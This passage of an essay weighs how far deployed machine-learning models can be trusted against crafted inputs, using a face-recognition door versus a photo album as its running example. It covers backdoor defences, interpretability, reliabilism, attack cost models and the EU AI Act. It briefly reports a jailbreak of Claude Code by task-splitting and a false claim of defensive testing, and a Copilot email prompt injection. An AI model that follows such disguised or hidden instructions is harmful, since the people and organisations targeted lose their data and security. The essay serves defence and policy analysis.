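Later work has looked for defences that work despite this limit. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, by using the suspect model to help build a clean one. The proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the attacker, who must make the backdoor work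 for a trigger input picked at random. A defender can then recognise the trigger when it arrives, provided the model belongs to a class simple enough to learn efficiently from examples. Nobody has shown that the networks that read road signs or write text meet either condition.

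## On what grounds can a deployed model be trusted?

Passing every feasible test doesn't prove that a model has no hidden weakness, but people still have to decide whether to use it. Here, trusting a model means relying on it for a stated job with good reason to expect that it will do the job well enough. Some philosophers think real trust requires something more. The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán reviews the debate over whether people can or should trust AI systems in that fuller sense, but people can decide whether to use a model without settling that debate.

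How far a deployed model can be trusted depends greatly on its stated job. Suppose a company sells a classifier that recognises faces. Given a picture, it outputs the name of the most similar person on its list of known people, or "unknown" if nobody is similar enough. A family uses it to sort 2,000 holiday photographs into one album per person. An office uses it, with the same weights, to open the door of a room full of medicines.

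If the classifier gets 1% of ordinary pictures wrong, 20 of 2,000 photographs end up in the wrong album and somebody has to move them. If it controls a door, an employee it fails to recognise has to ring for a guard, but a stranger it mistakes for an employee gets in, and may have spent weeks preparing to do so. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field grew up around jobs like sorting the album, such as reading handwriting and labelling images online, where a mistake does little harm. In high-stakes decisions, even one error may be unacceptable.

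### Must people be able to follow the model's reasoning?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends that developers use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. These are models whose form is restricted so that people can follow them, such as a short list of rules.

If a decision can ruin someone's life, the people responsible must be able to find out how the model reached it. Nobody can follow the calculation in a deep network, so developers often add a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model always agreed with the network, the developer could use it instead, so the two must differ somewhere. An explanation that matches the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. An explanation may also explain very little. One popular method highlights the parts of a picture that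 influenced the answer. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog in which the method highlights much the same areas to explain "Siberian husky" as it does to explain "transverse flute".

Rudin's other main premise is that interpretable models usually lose little or no accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts equally well. With fewer entries, it also leaves less room for clerical error. If staff mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

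This premise is weakest for images, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own, unlike a feature such as age. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though developers can still build some forms of it into models without losing accuracy.

A model that people can read may also be easy to attack. The spam filters that Lowd and Meek evaded added up one weight per word, and decision trees were the most easily fooled of the five kinds of digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues compared. An office that can read its face classifier might discover that it gives glasses too much weight, but a burglar who obtained a copy could discover the same thing. Attacks also cause problems for explanations of deep networks. Bastounis and colleagues altered a photograph of a peacock so that a network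 classified it as a scorpion, and no sensible account of the picture could justify that classification. They also cite research in which attackers manipulated the explanations. A guard who checks the system's explanation for opening the door might therefore be reassured by a false one.

In medicine, choosing an interpretable model over a more accurate black box could lead to deaths. If the black box finds 95 of every 100 tumours and the interpretable model finds 90, choosing the interpretable one means missing five more. Critics have therefore called the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system even if it is less accurate. A black box's greater accuracy doesn't help patients if doctors ignore its results, but whether they would ignore them needs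 to be tested in a trial, and the answer could differ between hospitals.

### Is a good record enough?

If results count for more than explanations in medicine, perhaps they should also count for more in judging a well-tested model whose workings no one understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs helped. Doctors have also been misled by convincing theories. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false.

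*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops this idea for computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends it to algorithms in general. Both start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a bad machine is luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, even if you don't know how the machine works.

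No human can check every step of a large computation, so Durán and Formanek look for evidence of reliability outside it. They list four sources:

- Verification and validation, which check that the program carries out the intended mathematics and that its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which in their sense means comparing models built on different assumptions.
- The history of successes and failures with similar methods.
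- Expert knowledge, which they consider a rather weak source by itself.

Durán and Formanek also require something that ordinary reliabilism doesn't, which is that a researcher who relies on one of these checks must have reasons to think it is reliable. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends.

Their example of robustness analysis is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The two were built quite differently but agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although one predicted infections in 5% to 10% more of the population. Such agreement is good evidence only if the models are unlikely to share a mistake. Machine learning models often do, so a second face classifier that also recognises the person at the office door should add little confidence.

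Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that an error can be serious enough to make us stop calling a program reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. For example, a program might pick out the right suspect from camera footage for years and then identify an innocent person. Durán (2025) tries to answer this objection in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*.

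Durán finds the challenge compelling and traces such errors to a check that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. The Ariane 5 rocket, for instance, failed about 37 seconds after its first launch because of software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. The software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that can't hold a number above 32,767, and the new flight path produced a larger value. Formal verification of the module, a mathematical check of the program against its specification, would have caught the error.

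That is a good answer for rockets, where engineers knew of a check they could have made. It helps less with crafted inputs, because no known check would find all of them.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

If a drug helps 95% of the patients in a trial, it should help about the same share of similar patients later. Publishing the result won't change that, because a disease can't use it to target the patients the drug doesn't help.

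The classifier at the office door is different, because however many lost visitors it has turned away, that is little evidence of how it would do against a burglar. If the office publishes the classifier's excellent record and names the model, the burglar also learns which model to practise on.

Antibiotics are a closer comparison. Bacteria don't plan, but the ones that survive treatment multiply, so a drug's past success becomes a less reliable guide as the drug is used. Doctors respond by testing for resistance and keeping some drugs in reserve. Resistance is still easier to manage than attacks on the door, because it shows up in samples from patients. A burglar can search for a way in at home, using a surrogate model, so the first attempt at the door may be the one that works.

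The comparison with drugs holds up well for the holiday album, because nobody gains when a beach photograph goes to the wrong cousin. If the family checks a few hundred sorted photographs and finds few errors, it has good grounds to let the classifier sort the rest. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) argues that no one can assess the reliability of such a process without considering the people involved and the ethical stakes. The two uses of the face classifier support this, since the same error rate is acceptable in only one of them.

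### When is a strange answer a mistake?

We can keep a record of a model's successes and failures only if we know which of its answers are wrong. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner questioned whether we do. If some adversarial examples contain real patterns that people can't see, as Ilyas and colleagues had argued, we need a way to tell whether such a pattern is worth investigating or is an artefact of the method. Lens flare is an artefact in photography. Real light causes the glowing disc in the photograph, but there is no such disc in the scene.

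In science, a pattern that people can't see could be a discovery. If a network found a faint texture in X-rays that predicted a disease, doctors would want to know about it even if no radiologist could see it.

A model that controls the door needs evidence that is hard to fake, which is a stricter requirement than evidence that is usually right. Suppose an employee called Anna has a camera that leaves a faint texture on every photograph it takes, and most of her pictures are self-portraits. The texture really does predict "Anna", and using it would probably improve the sorting of the family's album. But at the door, a burglar could reproduce the texture on a pair of glasses and be mistaken for Anna.

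### Trusting only what someone has proved

A sceptic might argue that people should rely on a model only within proven limits. Attackers choose their inputs and can pick ones that nobody tested, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated set.

Nguyen describes several ways to do this. Besides certifying that small changes to an input can't alter a classifier's answer, researchers can prove that a machine controlled by a neural network stays within safe limits, or use a proof checker to verify a model's output. The last approach can be very strong, because if a language model writes a mathematical proof and the checker accepts it, it doesn't matter how often the model is wrong. But Nguyen notes that formal methods either are hard to scale to modern networks or need a precise statement of what counts as correct.

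Nobody can give such a statement for "this is Anna". The office could get a robustness certificate for small changes to a picture, but Bastounis and colleagues mention coloured spectacles that fool face recognition, and these change a picture far more than the certificate covers.

If the office relied only on proofs, it couldn't use the classifier at the door. The family would also have to give up its album, which seems absurd when the worst outcome is a misplaced photograph. Requiring proof is therefore too strict as a general rule, but it suits some parts of the door system very well. For example, an engineer may well be able to prove that the lock never opens unless the reader has accepted a valid badge, because that is an exact claim about a short program.

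### How often do crafted inputs do harm?

How much protection a deployed model needs depends on what attackers do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff had therefore not made adversarial machine learning a priority. Apruzzese's team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

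Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a company's detector of phishing sites, web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks. This is useful evidence about ordinary criminals, but the sample excluded any page that made the detector confidently wrong, which is the kind of mistake Biggio and colleagues designed their gradient attack to produce. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

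Skilled attackers may not need gradients. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviews eight of the best-known "real-world" cases. Several were the work of researchers rather than criminals. The clearest case of serious harm was in China, where fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. In another case, files got past the antivirus product Cylance when they contained strings from its list of trusted programs, much as spam once got past filters by including words typical of legitimate email.

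There is little more recent evidence on gradient attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. But it bases this on Apruzzese and colleagues rather than on an independent search.

Crafted text has a clearer record of harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping with defensive security tests. Earlier that year, Microsoft fixed a flaw that researchers had found in its Copilot assistant. A single email with hidden instructions could have extracted a company's data, but Microsoft knew of no customers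 who had been affected.

A lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence than it seems that the door can be trusted. If a burglar gets in by fooling the classifier, the log records an ordinary visit by Anna.

### Protecting the door instead of the model

Raff and colleagues think most companies should change the system around a model before they try to make the model robust. Robust training is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Attackers tend to take the easiest route, so blocking that route may do more good than improving the model.

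They offer a simple model of the costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through robust training, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is the better choice if

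cₐ · p · (A − z) > cₙ · (1 − p) · z.

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents, and the right side is the harm done by its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z < pA. If A is 95% and one input in a hundred is an attack, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate on ordinary inputs to be worth using. For the family album, p is almost zero, so the robust model is not worth any loss of accuracy.

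For the door, whether robust training is worthwhile depends on the cost of a break-in. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.81% to 83.51%. If those figures are a rough guide and one picture in a thousand is an attack, robust training is worthwhile when a successful attack costs more than 123 times as much as an ordinary error. But this assumes that the robust model is as accurate on attacked pictures as on ordinary ones, and the real network got only 43.51% of attacked pictures right. With that figure in place of A − z, the ratio rises to about 236. A theft of medicines could easily cost that much more than keeping an employee waiting, so robust training may be worthwhile for the door, although the classifier would still fail on more than half of the attacked pictures.

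The office can do a lot more by changing the system around the classifier. Suppose it has 500 employees, and a random stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking enough like any given employee to match. If a match with anyone opens the door, the stranger has about a 0.5% chance of getting in. If everyone must first present a badge and the classifier compares the face only with the badge's owner, even a stranger with a stolen badge has only a 0.001% chance. A deliberate attacker now needs a badge and must also make the classifier mistake them for its owner. On an unfamiliar model, causing that particular error is much harder than causing any error at all.

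Other measures limit what an attacker can learn or do:

- The door answers only "match" or "no match", without a score, and locks after a few failed attempts. This makes it hard to estimate the gradient by querying.
- A guard can see the entrance. As Raff and colleagues observe about a printed patch designed to be worn on a hat, an odd-looking disguise may attract the very attention that its wearer wants to avoid.
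- The office adds a digital signature to each employee's photograph and name. If someone later swaps a photograph, the signature no longer matches.
- A second lock protects the most dangerous medicines, so one wrong answer doesn't give access to everything.

Large companies already combine machine learning with other methods. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix the two. A spammer has to get past every layer, and the delay before a verdict makes it harder to learn from failed attempts.

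But layers can fail together. A dishonest employee could lend out a badge, describe the camera and tell an accomplice when the guard takes a break. The office also has to find out whether its measures work. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate an upper limit on how common attacks are. At the door, if staff check 300 random entries and find no intruder, they can be 95% confident that intruders make up less than 1% of entries. But with 1,000 entries a week, that could still mean nearly ten intruders.

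Some systems also cannot control who supplies their inputs. Anyone can buy an antivirus program and study it at home, so its maker has little choice but to make the model more robust. Raff and colleagues say that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others also need robust models. They expect this need to spread, because once a company has blocked the easier routes of attack, attacking the model becomes the easiest option left.

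### What do the rules require?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Bastounis and colleagues quote a 2023 version, under which such systems "shall be resilient" to outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The final text keeps this duty and lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate.

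These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties may not apply to the office's door at all, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm someone's identity to let them into a building.

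Bastounis and colleagues object to reliability rules that are worded in general terms, without numbers. They argue that such rules must take account of the theorems showing that, under some conditions, every accurate classifier is vulnerable to small changes. Photographs may not meet those conditions, but the objection doesn't depend on the theorems alone. The 74% CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures at a budget of 8/255. It would fail a rule requiring it to be "resilient" if that meant that no attack succeeds. If the rule allows some attacks to succeed, the developer needs to know how many.

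There is also a good case for flexible wording, because no single budget suits a face classifier, a spam filter and a medical scanner. Stronger attacks would soon make a fixed score out of date, and developers would train for the kind of change used in the official test. That can leave a model weak against other changes, as with the two adversarially trained classifiers that were the easiest of eight to fool with edited photographs. The final text of Article 15 also requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the office can count its badges and guard as part of its security.

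A sensible compromise is to keep the general duty in the law and put the numbers in technical standards and each system's documents. The Act partly does this by requiring providers to state in the instructions the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested a high-risk system. A buyer can then ask what budget they used and how strong the attack was. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks helps buyers word such questions, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

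The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning is more specific about where a model may be used. It covers systems that assist a human crew or work with one, and expects the developer to define the conditions in which the model is meant to operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and monitor the model in service. Nguyen explains that this is harder than in the rest of aeronautics because testing in AI has to take the place of a well-understood theory, rather than confirm that a system behaves as the theory predicts.

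### Evidence for the album and for the door

The same approach works for the face classifier. Each buyer can write down the job, the conditions and the acceptable errors, then ask for evidence that covers all three.

| | Holiday album | Secure door |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | A look through a few hundred sorted photographs | Thousands of separate visits by employees and strangers, with the actual camera and lighting |
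| Crafted inputs | No test needed | A search by skilled testers who know the model and try masks, screens, printed photographs and patterned glasses |
| Proof | None needed | A proof that the lock can't open without a valid badge |
| Surroundings | A way to move photographs between albums | Badges, limits on attempts, a guard and a signed list of employees |
| After an update | Another quick look | New tests of accuracy and new attacks |

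For the door's classifier, the office should also ask what the testers have broken before. Even if the testers are very good, the evidence supports relying on the whole entrance, with its badges and guard, not on the classifier alone. If the room held something a foreign intelligence service wanted, this would not be enough, and the office should let the classifier raise an alarm but never open the door.
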